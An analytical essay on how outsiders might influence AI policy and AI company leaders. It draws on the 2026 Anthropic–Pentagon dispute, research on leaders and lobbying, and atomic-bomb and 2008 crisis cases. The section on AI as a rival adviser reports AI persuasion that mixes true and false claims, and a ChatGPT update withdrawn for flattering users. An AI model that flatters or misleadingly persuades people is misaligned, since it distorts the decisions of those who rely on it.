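The longest dispute between the US government and an AI company began over contract terms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told it to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new terms, and Anthropic refused on the second day.

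On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth named the company a *supply chain risk*, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked these measures within a month. In August she ruled that Hegseth had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticising the government.

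But Hegseth had used two procurement laws, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government needed to win only one of the two cases. On 25 September a different court, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to make it refuse military tasks. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but it doesn't cover the rest of the government.

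Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The dispute had by then lasted almost nine months. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

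The case also raises doubt about how much an official's advice matters. The Pentagon's stated reasons came largely from an under secretary's memorandum, the kind of document an adviser would hope to write. But MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former senior officials told the court the decision had come before the reasons. Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he formally made it. If the former officials are right, a more careful memorandum would not have changed the decision.

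The 17 included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and two former national security advisers, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. They had held some of the posts that someone seeking influence would most want. Once out of office, they could only write to a court about a decision others had made.

Hegseth never got the contract terms he wanted. The Commerce Department got more from Anthropic in June, when the company made further security changes to restore access to its models. DW reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks itself and to cooperate with the government. Commerce probably had more leverage because its export controls had cut off every customer of Anthropic's best models, while the Pentagon could take away only defence work. The export control order named only Anthropic, but OpenAI also held back GPT-5.6 while it talked to officials every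 day.

### Which posts came near the decision

Formal roles would have been a poor guide to which officials got involved in June. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem first with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who doesn't oversee AI testing. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then acted at Trump's direction. When Amodei told him the order meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

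After the order to withdraw the models, technical staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, and at the National Security Agency judged Anthropic's first fixes inadequate. Anthropic made more, which the heads of several agencies gradually approved. So a specialist in one of these offices could affect when the models came back and on what conditions, but apparently had little to do with the order itself.

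The group in charge of AI policy changed greatly in four months. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) listed Lutnick, Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the economic adviser Ryan Baasch and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross among those leading on AI. Sacks had already stepped back, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave. In October Trump gave the task of coordinating AI policy to four other officials, who would report to him and to Wiles, the only person in both groups.

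The others may still have influence, and Lutnick had recovered after falling out of favour. But the new leader, Jay Clayton, became director of national intelligence only on 3 August. He is a corporate lawyer who was previously the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. Hardly anyone trying to influence AI policy in 2025 would have thought to befriend him.

### Getting in and staying in

Fellowships pay outsiders to work in a congressional office or an agency for a year or two. Agencies can also borrow experts from universities and non-profits, usually for up to two years at first, and they hire permanent staff. Political appointments come closest to the big decisions, but they usually go to people the president's circle already knows, and the most senior also need Senate approval.

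Secret work requires a security clearance, which an employer has to sponsor. In late 2024, the agency that runs most of the checks took an average of about eight months to process the fastest 90% of top-secret cases. Someone who starts looking for a job at the end of 2026, finds one in six months and then waits eight months for clearance would first see top-secret material in early 2028, just after Jurkovic's median date for AGI. New staff can do other work in the meantime, and some get temporary clearances. In January 2025, Trump granted these to a list of incoming White House staff whose checks weren't finished. A president in a hurry can do this again, but for people he has already chosen.

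Then the new official has to still be there when it matters. If appointees have a 40% chance of leaving each year, the share still in post after three years is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22%

An annual departure rate of 40% appears realistic, based on past turnover. In 1994 the Government Accountability Office found that Senate-confirmed appointees stayed in a post for a median of about two years, which implies that about 29% leave each year and 35% remain after three years. Kathryn Dunn Tenpas of the Brookings Institution tracked the most senior staff around the president and found that 92% of those posts had changed hands by the end of Trump's first term. That implies that 47% leave each year and 15% remain after three years.

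Placing several people helps less than it seems to. If each of five appointees has a 40% chance of leaving each year, and their departures are unrelated, the chance that at least one is still in post after three years is 70%. But a new president usually replaces the previous president's appointees together, and the next term begins in January 2029, so a movement could easily lose all five at once.

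Permanent civil servants have more secure jobs. About 6% of them left the government in the 2023 fiscal year, and at that rate 83% would remain after three years. New recruits have less protection, and in 2025 the Trump administration dismissed large numbers of people who were still on probation. Civil servants are further from the final decision, but a technical job can sometimes give them real influence, as it did for the testers who delayed Fable's return.

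### What lasted from 2023

People worried about AI risk have already tried to gain influence in Washington this way. Politico reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which got much of its money from Open Philanthropy, was paying for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Some critics objected to a private funder having such a role. The placements were temporary, so anyone who arrived in 2023 had to find another post within about two years. Fellows could keep their experience and contacts, but these are useful only if a later employer wants them.

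On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests to the government. Politico later reported that RAND, a think tank that also received money from Open Philanthropy, had helped draft the order. If so, outsiders with the right expertise changed binding national policy within months, as proponents of influence hope to do.

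The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports regular, but had not finished it when Trump took office. He revoked the executive order on his first day, 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

Trump did not want Biden's reporting rules, but the testing body survived because his officials needed people who could test models. The Commerce Department had announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Its first director left soon after Trump returned to office, and in June 2025 Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and refocused it on national security and competition with foreign AI. A year later, its staff were helping to decide whether Fable could return.

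Britain's record is better still. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created an AI taskforce in 2023 under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, and made it the AI Safety Institute that November. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 the new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and removed bias and free speech from its remit. By 2026 the institute was testing Fable's safeguards for Anthropic before the model's release.

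An organisation may last longer than an order because it has staff, a budget and skills that ministers of any party can use, whereas a new president can cancel an order with one signature. The British institute also relied mainly on companies' voluntary cooperation, so it had few enemies in the industry.

But the British institute faced less political opposition than Biden's order did. Labour had promised tighter rules for the most powerful AI, so it had good reason to keep an institute that studied it, while the Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order. The American case alone is a fairer comparison, because the same president ended the order and kept the testing body. It supports the same conclusion, but it is only one example.

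Both organisations had to change their purpose to fit the new government. The change mattered little to someone worried about cyberattacks or losing control of AI, because those subjects still counted as security. But someone who had joined to work on bias would have kept their job without being able to do the work they had joined for.

They may also have lasted because they were weak. The British institute can't stop an American release, and its tests couldn't protect British users when Washington withdrew Fable. The American testers had a say in Fable's return only because Lutnick's order had already taken it offline. If they could block any model on their own authority, companies would have more reason to lobby against them, and a new president would have more reason to replace them.

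### Washington since September 2026

In mid-September Trump rejected guardrails on AI, as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). On 29 September he announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump also signed a binding executive order that day, which requires agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

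On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, with Clayton in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role, so the report is due around the start of February 2027. They are also expected to review how the government hears about AI break-ins and other incidents. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes Clayton as saying that "the risk of not being first is high".

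Trump probably changed his mind less than these dates suggest. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, he had said about a month before announcing this AI task force that he would set one up, so the idea seems to predate his remarks about guardrails. On the day of the accord he also vowed never to "stifle" AI. He had moved from opposing rules to welcoming promises that companies could break without penalty.

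The reports name the people who signed the accord and those who took charge, but they don't establish who persuaded Trump to go even that far. The executives who met him are obvious candidates, as is Wiles, who had worked with Bessent earlier in the year to reopen talks with Anthropic. Any adviser who cites the accord as proof of influence should therefore have evidence of what Trump would otherwise have done.

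The most visible result since then is another task force, which the Justice Department created in a memorandum of 13 October and announced on 5 November. It is meant to coordinate the department's AI cases and deal with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its targets as foreign states, criminals and companies that misuse AI or break the law. The task force's proposals are meant to avoid "burdensome regulation", and nothing in its remit would slow a takeoff. It absorbs an earlier AI task force that Pam Bondi announced in January as attorney general, a post Todd Blanche held by November. It is not publicly known whether the accord has changed anything inside the six companies.

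Congress may soon have more job openings. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate technology companies' dealings with Trump. The investigating committees will need staff who understand AI. These staff can help summon executives and demand documents, but they can't take a model offline.

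Congress has also given the Pentagon a committee that a president can't abolish by decree. A December 2025 law required an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to study where AI is heading and what risks it brings, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, within days of the report from Clayton's group. People who already work for members of either body could still affect its recommendations. Someone who applied for a top-secret clearance in December 2026 would probably receive it about six months too late to affect either report.

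## Earning the trust of the people in charge

A leader can take advice from someone they trust even if that person has no post, vote or security clearance. Proponents expect this trust to become more valuable in a fast takeoff, because leaders short of time can't check advice and have to judge it by who gives it.

Suppose a chief executive expects one in five proposals from strangers to be sound, while an old adviser's proposals have been sound four times out of five. Suppose also that acting on a sound proposal does as much good as acting on an unsound one does harm. If the chief executive has a month to decide, staff can check every proposal, so a stranger with a good idea has a fair chance. But if there are only three days and no time for checks, it makes sense to follow the adviser and ignore the stranger, even if the stranger is right.

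The same lack of time works against most advisers, though. A leader with three days to decide might call six people, so the twentieth most trusted adviser would have little more influence than a stranger.

Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2013) made a similar argument about the 2008 financial crisis in *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times*. They expected officials who had to act at once, with little oversight, to rely on "a small network of established confidantes". Acemoglu and colleagues worried that self-interest would bias even well-meant advice, and that the usual checks on it would be weaker in a crisis.

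Earning a leader's trust helps only if it matters who is in charge, the adviser can reach the leader, being heard changes what the leader does, and the leader still has power during the takeoff. Researchers have tested some of these conditions on politicians, but not on the heads of AI companies.

### Whether it matters who is in charge

If competition would push any chief executive into the same decisions, winning one over achieves nothing. It is hard to test whether individual leaders matter, because leaders often change for reasons that also affect the results. For example, a recession can bring down a government, and growth then recovers no matter who takes over.

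Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided the problem by studying national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of these deaths had nothing to do with the economy. They found 57 usable cases between 1945 and 2000. For each, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

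On average, growth neither rose nor fell. But it changed by more than usual in one direction or the other, and the variance of the changes was 1.312 times what ordinary ups and downs would produce. Growth in these countries normally varied by about 6 percentage points from year to year. If successive leaders are no more alike than any two leaders, then a leader who is one standard deviation better than average adds about

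6 × √((1.312 − 1) / 5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points of growth a year

After ten years, the economy would be about 16% larger than under an average leader.

Nearly all of the effect came from autocracies, where the figure was 2.1 points, and it was strongest under autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature. Income per person in Mozambique shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies, but only 22 of the leaders had governed democracies, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

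A chief executive whose board rarely objects is more like an autocrat than a prime minister, so these results give some support to trying to earn that executive's trust. But rivals and investors can restrict a chief executive as much as a legislature would, though perhaps only on some decisions. Jones and Olken found clear changes in monetary policy after autocrats died, but only ambiguous changes in trade and government spending. Similarly, the head of an AI company might be free to triple the safety team's computing power but unable to pause development for six months.

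Showing that leaders matter in general is also much easier than identifying which ones do. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated how much individual national leaders had contributed to economic growth and found that few had a statistically significant effect, even with decades of data on most countries. Someone choosing between the heads of five AI companies has much less evidence to use, mainly a few years of public statements.

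### What gets someone a meeting

In the summer of 2013 the American campaign group CREDO Action was looking for support in the House of Representatives for a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed the offices of 191 representatives, all from one party, and asked each to meet about a dozen local members of the group, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The emails to 64 offices, chosen at random, called these members "local campaign donors", while the emails to the other 127 called them only "local constituents".

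*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports that the representative or chief of staff met the group in 12.5% of the offices that knew about the donations and 2.4% of those that didn't. These percentages represent only eight and three offices, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The emails never claimed that anyone had given money to the representative they were sent to. The offices may have hoped for future donations or assumed that donors cared a lot about the issue.

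The meetings seem to have changed little. Nine representatives added their names to the bill during the experiment, and the share was the same in both groups. Kalla and Broockman warn that nine is too few to show whether access affects decisions. But several of the offices that backed the bill had never replied to the meeting request, so the organization had influence, or at least agreement, without access.

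Donating to a governor or senator who has a say over AI would probably make it easier to meet them. The head of a frontier AI company doesn't need campaign money, and is more likely to make time for someone who brings talented recruits, early warning of a problem, or the approval of people the company wants to impress. OpenAI may have given Open Philanthropy its board seat partly to gain that kind of approval. In any of these cases, a leader gives up very little by agreeing to a half-hour conversation, compared with changing a policy.

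### Ties in a financial crisis

On 21 November 2008, news leaked that Barack Obama would nominate Timothy Geithner as treasury secretary. Geithner ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and knew many of the city's bankers. Congress had just given the Treasury a $700 billion rescue programme and wide discretion over which firms to help. If ties are worth more in a crisis, the shares of firms connected to Geithner should have risen on the news.

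The published version of the study, *The value of connections in turbulent times* (2016), identified connected firms in three ways: by their executives' meetings with Geithner, as listed in his official diary, by their executives' service with him on non-profit boards, and by whether the firm was based in New York City. Adjusted for market movements, connected firms' shares gained about 6% relative to those of other financial firms after the first full day of trading, and about 12% after ten days.

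The government also rescued Citigroup that weekend, and Citigroup had closer ties to Geithner than any other firm. To separate the two events, Acemoglu and colleagues removed Citigroup and every firm whose shares tended to move closely with it. The effect remained, but in the main comparisons only 12 of the remaining firms had met Geithner and only 8 shared a board with him. In January 2009, when his unpaid taxes put his nomination in doubt, the firms that had met him fell 7.9 percentage points behind the others in four days. Connected firms also fell behind on the two other measures of connection, but those results were not statistically significant.

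Timing made a great difference. Firms connected to four other treasury secretaries, who took office in calmer times, saw no such gain. Goldman Sachs shares even fell slightly when its chief executive, Henry Paulson, was nominated in 2006. And firms that knew Geithner made no unusual gains from the rescue of the bank Bear Stearns in March 2008. He knew much the same bankers in March as in November, so the difference was how much he could do for them.

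This is the best evidence that old ties become more valuable in an emergency, but share prices reflect what investors expected Geithner to do, and investors may have been wrong. The bankers also had an easier task than most people who hope to influence an AI company, because Geithner already wanted to stop banks from failing and needed people who understood them. An advocate who wants a chief executive to give up a lead over a rival, or to care about the welfare of chickens, would probably have to change the executive's goals.

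Acemoglu and colleagues point out that connections can also work through hiring. An official who suddenly has many posts to fill looks first to people he knows. If he hires them from a firm, they can then help that firm from inside government. An adviser whom a leader trusts on AI safety might likewise do more good by recommending three capable people than by giving advice.

### When the contact loses power

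A relationship with a leader is worth much less once the leader leaves. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) found that when a US senator left office, lobbyists who had once worked for that senator immediately brought in about 24% less revenue, and their revenue didn't recover. VoxEU cites this result alongside a finding by Marianne Bertrand and colleagues that lobbyists change the issues they work on when their friends in Congress move to different committees. Clients seem to pay more for a lobbyist's connections than for their knowledge of the subject.

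The lobbyists still kept about three-quarters of their revenue because they had skills, a reputation and other contacts to sell. Someone who has spent five years cultivating one chief executive, and has no other reason to be at the company, could lose nearly all their influence if that person leaves. Sam Altman was out of his job for only five days in 2023, but an adviser who knew only him would have had nobody to call during the most important of them. It is safer to know the deputy, a director and the head of security as well, even if each of those relationships is weaker.

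### Three attempts to advise on the atomic bomb

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He worked with Albert Einstein on a letter to warn President Franklin Roosevelt, whom neither of them knew well enough to approach. In July a friend put Szilard in touch with Alexander Sachs, an economist who had worked on Roosevelt's 1932 campaign. Sachs could get an appointment with Roosevelt and offered to deliver a letter. In August Szilard also tried to enlist the aviator Charles Lindbergh as a messenger, without success.

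Einstein signed the letter on 2 August, but war broke out in Europe and Sachs didn't see Roosevelt until 11 October, when he explained the danger. Roosevelt replied that the point was to keep the Nazis from blowing America up, and told an aide that this required action. Ten days later, a new government committee on uranium met for the first time.

The committee's first grant for experiments was $6,000, and progress was slow for the next two years. The project became serious only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, took their findings to Roosevelt that October. Unlike Sachs, Bush could see the president regularly and had an organisation to carry out the decision. So Sachs, the most famous example of a well-connected messenger, secured only a small first step, and Bush needed his post and better evidence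 to secure the rest.

Niels Bohr had far more standing in physics than Sachs and reached both leaders who mattered. After escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943, he became convinced that Britain and America should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, to reduce the risk of an arms race. His friend Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, took the idea early in 1944 to Roosevelt, who seemed interested. Winston Churchill saw Bohr in May for about half an hour and was hostile. In August Roosevelt talked with Bohr for more than an hour, and Bohr left believing the president agreed with him and would raise the matter with Churchill.

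Churchill and Roosevelt met at Roosevelt's home the next month. They rejected Bohr's idea in writing and ordered enquiries to make sure he wasn't leaking information, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill suggested confining him. Bohr had earlier shown British intelligence a letter from a Soviet physicist inviting him to Moscow, but this didn't prevent the suspicion, and his colleagues had to vouch for him.

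Sachs's request was much easier to grant. In 1939 the United States had no policy on atomic weapons, the first step cost almost nothing, and Roosevelt already wanted to stay ahead of Germany. Bohr asked him to give up a secret that had taken about five years and a great deal of money to develop, against the wishes of his closest ally. Two cases can't show which difference mattered most, but they suggest that an adviser should speak before the policy is settled, and that a leader's personal warmth is a poor guide to what the leader will do.

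In the third attempt, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, wrote a report in June 1945 opposing a surprise atomic attack on Japan. They proposed demonstrating the bomb on an uninhabited site and warned that using it without notice would start an arms race. Franck took the report to Washington but couldn't see the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, so he left it with Stimson's office. There is no good evidence that President Harry Truman read it.

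Better access might not have helped Franck's group, because the group was late and the scientists who did have access disagreed with it. A committee advising Truman had already recommended on 1 June that the US use the bomb without warning. The committee's scientific panel included Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, who had the government's trust. Within days of Franck's trip, the panel reported that it saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

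That spring, Szilard, one of the seven, had tried to repeat his 1939 success. Einstein signed another letter asking Roosevelt to meet Szilard, but Roosevelt died on 12 April before dealing with it. Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes, who would soon become secretary of state. Byrnes later wrote that Szilard's manner and his wish to take part in policy had made a bad impression on him. Szilard's access in 1939 had depended on Roosevelt, so he had to start again with a stranger.

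### AI as a rival adviser

Future leaders may ask an AI before they call anyone. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT for a second opinion. At any hour, the head of a frontier AI company could consult a model that is better than any the public has and has access to the company's data.

AI that can check proposals quickly could undermine the reason for expecting trust to matter more in a fast takeoff. In the example of the chief executive with three days to decide, the stranger loses because nobody has time to check the proposal. If an AI can check it in an hour, and the chief executive believes the result, a stranger with a good plan has a chance. The longtime adviser would keep an advantage only on questions the AI can't settle, such as which goals to pursue or whether a rival will keep a promise.

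An AI might also argue for a view of its own or its maker's, and there is now good evidence that it would be persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated how far they agreed with a position on a British political issue, from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

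| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with the control group | How much further AI moved opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

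The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while a debater needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable facts per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and both persuaded them about equally well. A busy leader who relies on an AI for a quick briefing might have the same trouble.

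In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

None of this evidence compares an AI with a trusted adviser. The participants were paid strangers with little at stake, and all the persuasion happened in writing. Hackenburg and colleagues say the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders the audience already knows and trusts. They also stopped people from pasting in prepared text, which an adviser could do. The AI's lead was a little smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, and a chief executive deciding about AI would know a lot. An adviser could also use an AI to prepare the case, then present it to a leader who would listen because they trust the adviser.

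Whether the participants' opinions stayed changed matters at least as much to anyone seeking lasting influence. The researchers contacted them again in September 2026, about ten months after most of the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had vanished when the researchers tested it after four and a half months.

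A single good conversation is therefore a poor long-term investment. An animal advocate who wins over an executive at a dinner in 2026 should expect most of the effect to fade by 2027 unless something sustains it, such as a friend who shares the view or a public commitment. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations make the change last.

If leaders come to rely on AI advice, the people who shape that advice gain some of the influence that personal advisers lose. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI companies can decide which positions their models will argue for. Joe Carlsmith, who helps design Claude's character at Anthropic, could then affect more decisions through that work than through a monthly lunch with the company's chief executive. Anthropic could also make Claude too agreeable. OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because it flattered users and endorsed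 bad ideas. A leader who uses an AI like that has a greater need for a person who will disagree, but may be less willing to listen to one.

### How advisers gain and lose trust

There is little direct research on how outsiders earn the trust of people who run AI companies, so the advice here relies on the cases above. An adviser needs a record that the leader can check, built on decisions small enough for the results to be known before the important one arrives. If an adviser predicts in January that a safety test will fail, and it fails in March, the leader has a reason to call the adviser in June. Someone who only makes claims about the next thirty years can't build such a record. Admitting a wrong prediction before the leader notices it probably helps too, because it makes the adviser's confidence more informative next time.

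Being useful also helps earn trust. The bankers Geithner knew could tell him things he needed to know that week. If an adviser brings a request to every meeting, the leader will treat the advice as lobbying.

Advisers can lose trust much faster than they earn it, sometimes without doing anything wrong. Bohr came under suspicion because he wanted to share a secret with the Soviet Union and had a friend in Moscow, although he had leaked nothing. People who advise several rival AI companies, or a company and the government that regulates it, are open to the same suspicion. They can reduce it by telling each side from the start who else they advise and by never passing on anything they heard in confidence.

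Public criticism can put influence at risk. Altman tried to remove Helen Toner from OpenAI's board over a critical paper, and Jacob Coxon presumably gave up any private influence over OpenAI and Anthropic by publicly attacking them. But an adviser who never criticises may keep being invited because leaders know they won't hear anything unwelcome.

Friendly meetings can hide a lack of influence for years. One warning sign is that the leader asks for your opinion after deciding, when your agreement is still useful but it is too late for your objections to matter. Another is that the leader starts to use your language in speeches while budgets, staff and deadlines stay the same. A third is that the leader agrees with everything you say and then, as Roosevelt did with Bohr, agrees with the next visitor.

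You can test your influence by writing down, before each meeting, what you expect the leader to do anyway, and then asking for one specific step by a specific date. Sachs, for example, got a committee within ten days. If several reasonable requests lead to nothing, you have access but little influence. Even when the leader takes the step, as Trump did with the September 2026 accord, other people may deserve the credit. Your claim to have influenced the decision is more believable if it contains a detail that only you proposed.

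## Preparing plans that leaders can use in a crisis

A written plan can remain useful after an adviser loses a leader's trust or the leader loses office, because a successor can use it without having met the people who wrote it. In October 2007 staff at the US Treasury drafted a scheme to prevent foreclosures by subsidising interest payments on mortgages. George W. Bush's administration had too little support in Congress to carry it out, but Barack Obama's administration adopted a refined version in March 2009, according to *The Financial Crisis* (Swagel 2009), an account by a former Treasury official.

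The drawback of a written plan is that it can become outdated, whereas an adviser can notice when circumstances change. A plan also helps only if somebody remembers that it exists and wants to use it.

### Waiting for a window

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of policy windows in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people who worked on American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He thought three things develop largely independently: the problems that officials worry about, the proposals that specialists work on, and political conditions such as the public mood or a change of government. A policy window opens when the three come together. Kingdon called the people who connect them *policy entrepreneurs*. They usually have their proposal long before the crisis and wait for a problem to attach it to.

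Milton Friedman, the free-market economist, similarly wrote in a 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people do then depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He saw it as his job to keep alternatives available until the politically impossible became inevitable.

People often quote Friedman's remark to encourage those who have ideas but no power, but in Kingdon's account, policy entrepreneurs need access to officials as well as a good proposal. A plan reduces the need for a relationship with one particular leader, but somebody still has to bring it to whoever is in charge when the policy window opens.

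### The bank rescue of 2008

Henry Paulson, Bush's Treasury secretary, asked his staff in February 2008 to work out emergency options with the Federal Reserve, according to *Bank Capital, Phase 1* by Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), who all worked on the rescue at the Treasury. Swagel, who wrote the resulting memo with his colleague Neel Kashkari, says the first list of options was drawn up in March, when the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed. Bank Director's *Break the Glass* reports that Paulson took both men and their plan to the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, in April.

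Swagel and Kashkari offered four options: the government could buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy shares in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages with a federal guarantee. They proposed a fund of $500 billion. One estimate at the time was that American financial institutions would lose $250 billion on mortgage securities.

Every option needed Congress to act, and the Treasury decided not to ask. Swagel thought approval was unimaginable while the economy was still growing. Officials also feared that a refusal would set off the panic they were trying to prevent. They concluded that Paulson and Bernanke could ask only when they could honestly say the financial system was close to collapse, by which time it might be too late.

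That moment came in mid-September, when Lehman Brothers failed and investors began pulling money out of funds they had thought were safe. On 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion. The House voted down the resulting bill on 29 September, and American shares fell almost 9% that day. Congress passed an amended version on 3 October.

Paulson had asked for the money to buy bad assets, his favourite option in the spring. Ten days after the law passed, he was offering to buy shares in the banks instead. Jester and colleagues explain that buying assets strengthens a bank only if the government overpays. Suppose a bank values a bundle of mortgages at $100. If the government pays $100, the bank has more cash but no larger cushion against losses. If the government pays $105, the cushion grows by $5. Spending the same $105 on new shares would increase the cushion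 by $105.

Buying assets would also have been slow. The Treasury would have had to choose among more than 20,000 mortgage securities, and its advisers thought that even small test auctions could not start before December. To buy shares, it needed only one standard contract. On 13 October the heads of nine large banks met at the Treasury and agreed to take part, with $125 billion set aside for them.

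The spring memo contained the option that officials eventually used, but few of the details. Staff worked out most of the terms of the share purchases in four days in October. The fund was 40% larger than the memo had proposed. The rescue also relied on a federal guarantee of new bank debt, which was not among the memo's four options.

Paulson could change course because the law let him buy any financial instrument that he and Bernanke thought necessary for stability. Jester and colleagues had doubted that buying assets would be enough and wanted the law to give the Treasury broad authority. But Swagel is convinced that Congress would have rejected an open request to buy bank shares. The Treasury's three-page proposal would have barred the courts from reviewing Paulson's decisions, and Congress reacted by adding several layers of oversight.

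These accounts come from people defending their own work, as Swagel admits. Nobody can say how much slower the rescue would have been without the memo. The people who wrote it were still at the Treasury when the crisis came, so the case doesn't test whether people can use a plan they didn't write.

### Britain's plan for the wrong pandemic

The British government abandoned its 2011 national pandemic strategy almost as soon as Covid-19 arrived, although in 2019 many people had thought Britain was among the best-prepared countries in the world for a pandemic. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry, concludes that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

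The planners had expected influenza and assumed that it would spread whatever anyone did, so they prepared to treat the sick and manage the deaths, and thought much less about stopping the disease. When Covid-19 came, Britain had no testing and contact-tracing system that it could scale up. Officials had not studied lockdowns in advance, so they had no guidelines on when to impose one or what it should achieve. George Osborne, who ran the Treasury until 2016, told the inquiry that no one had thought a lockdown was possible until China imposed one.

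Officials recorded in November 2018, and again a year later, that the old strategy needed a "refresh", but Hallett found that they had only minor changes in mind. She agreed with Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, that such documents should carry an expiry date. She also recommended that the government reassess its emergency strategy and hold a full pandemic exercise at least every three years, and that outside critics regularly challenge its plans.

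Three years between reviews would be far too long for an AI company's emergency plan. If the trend that METR measured in November 2026 continued, AI could finish tasks about 1,000 times longer at each review than at the last one. Anyone writing such a plan should expect to revise it every few months.

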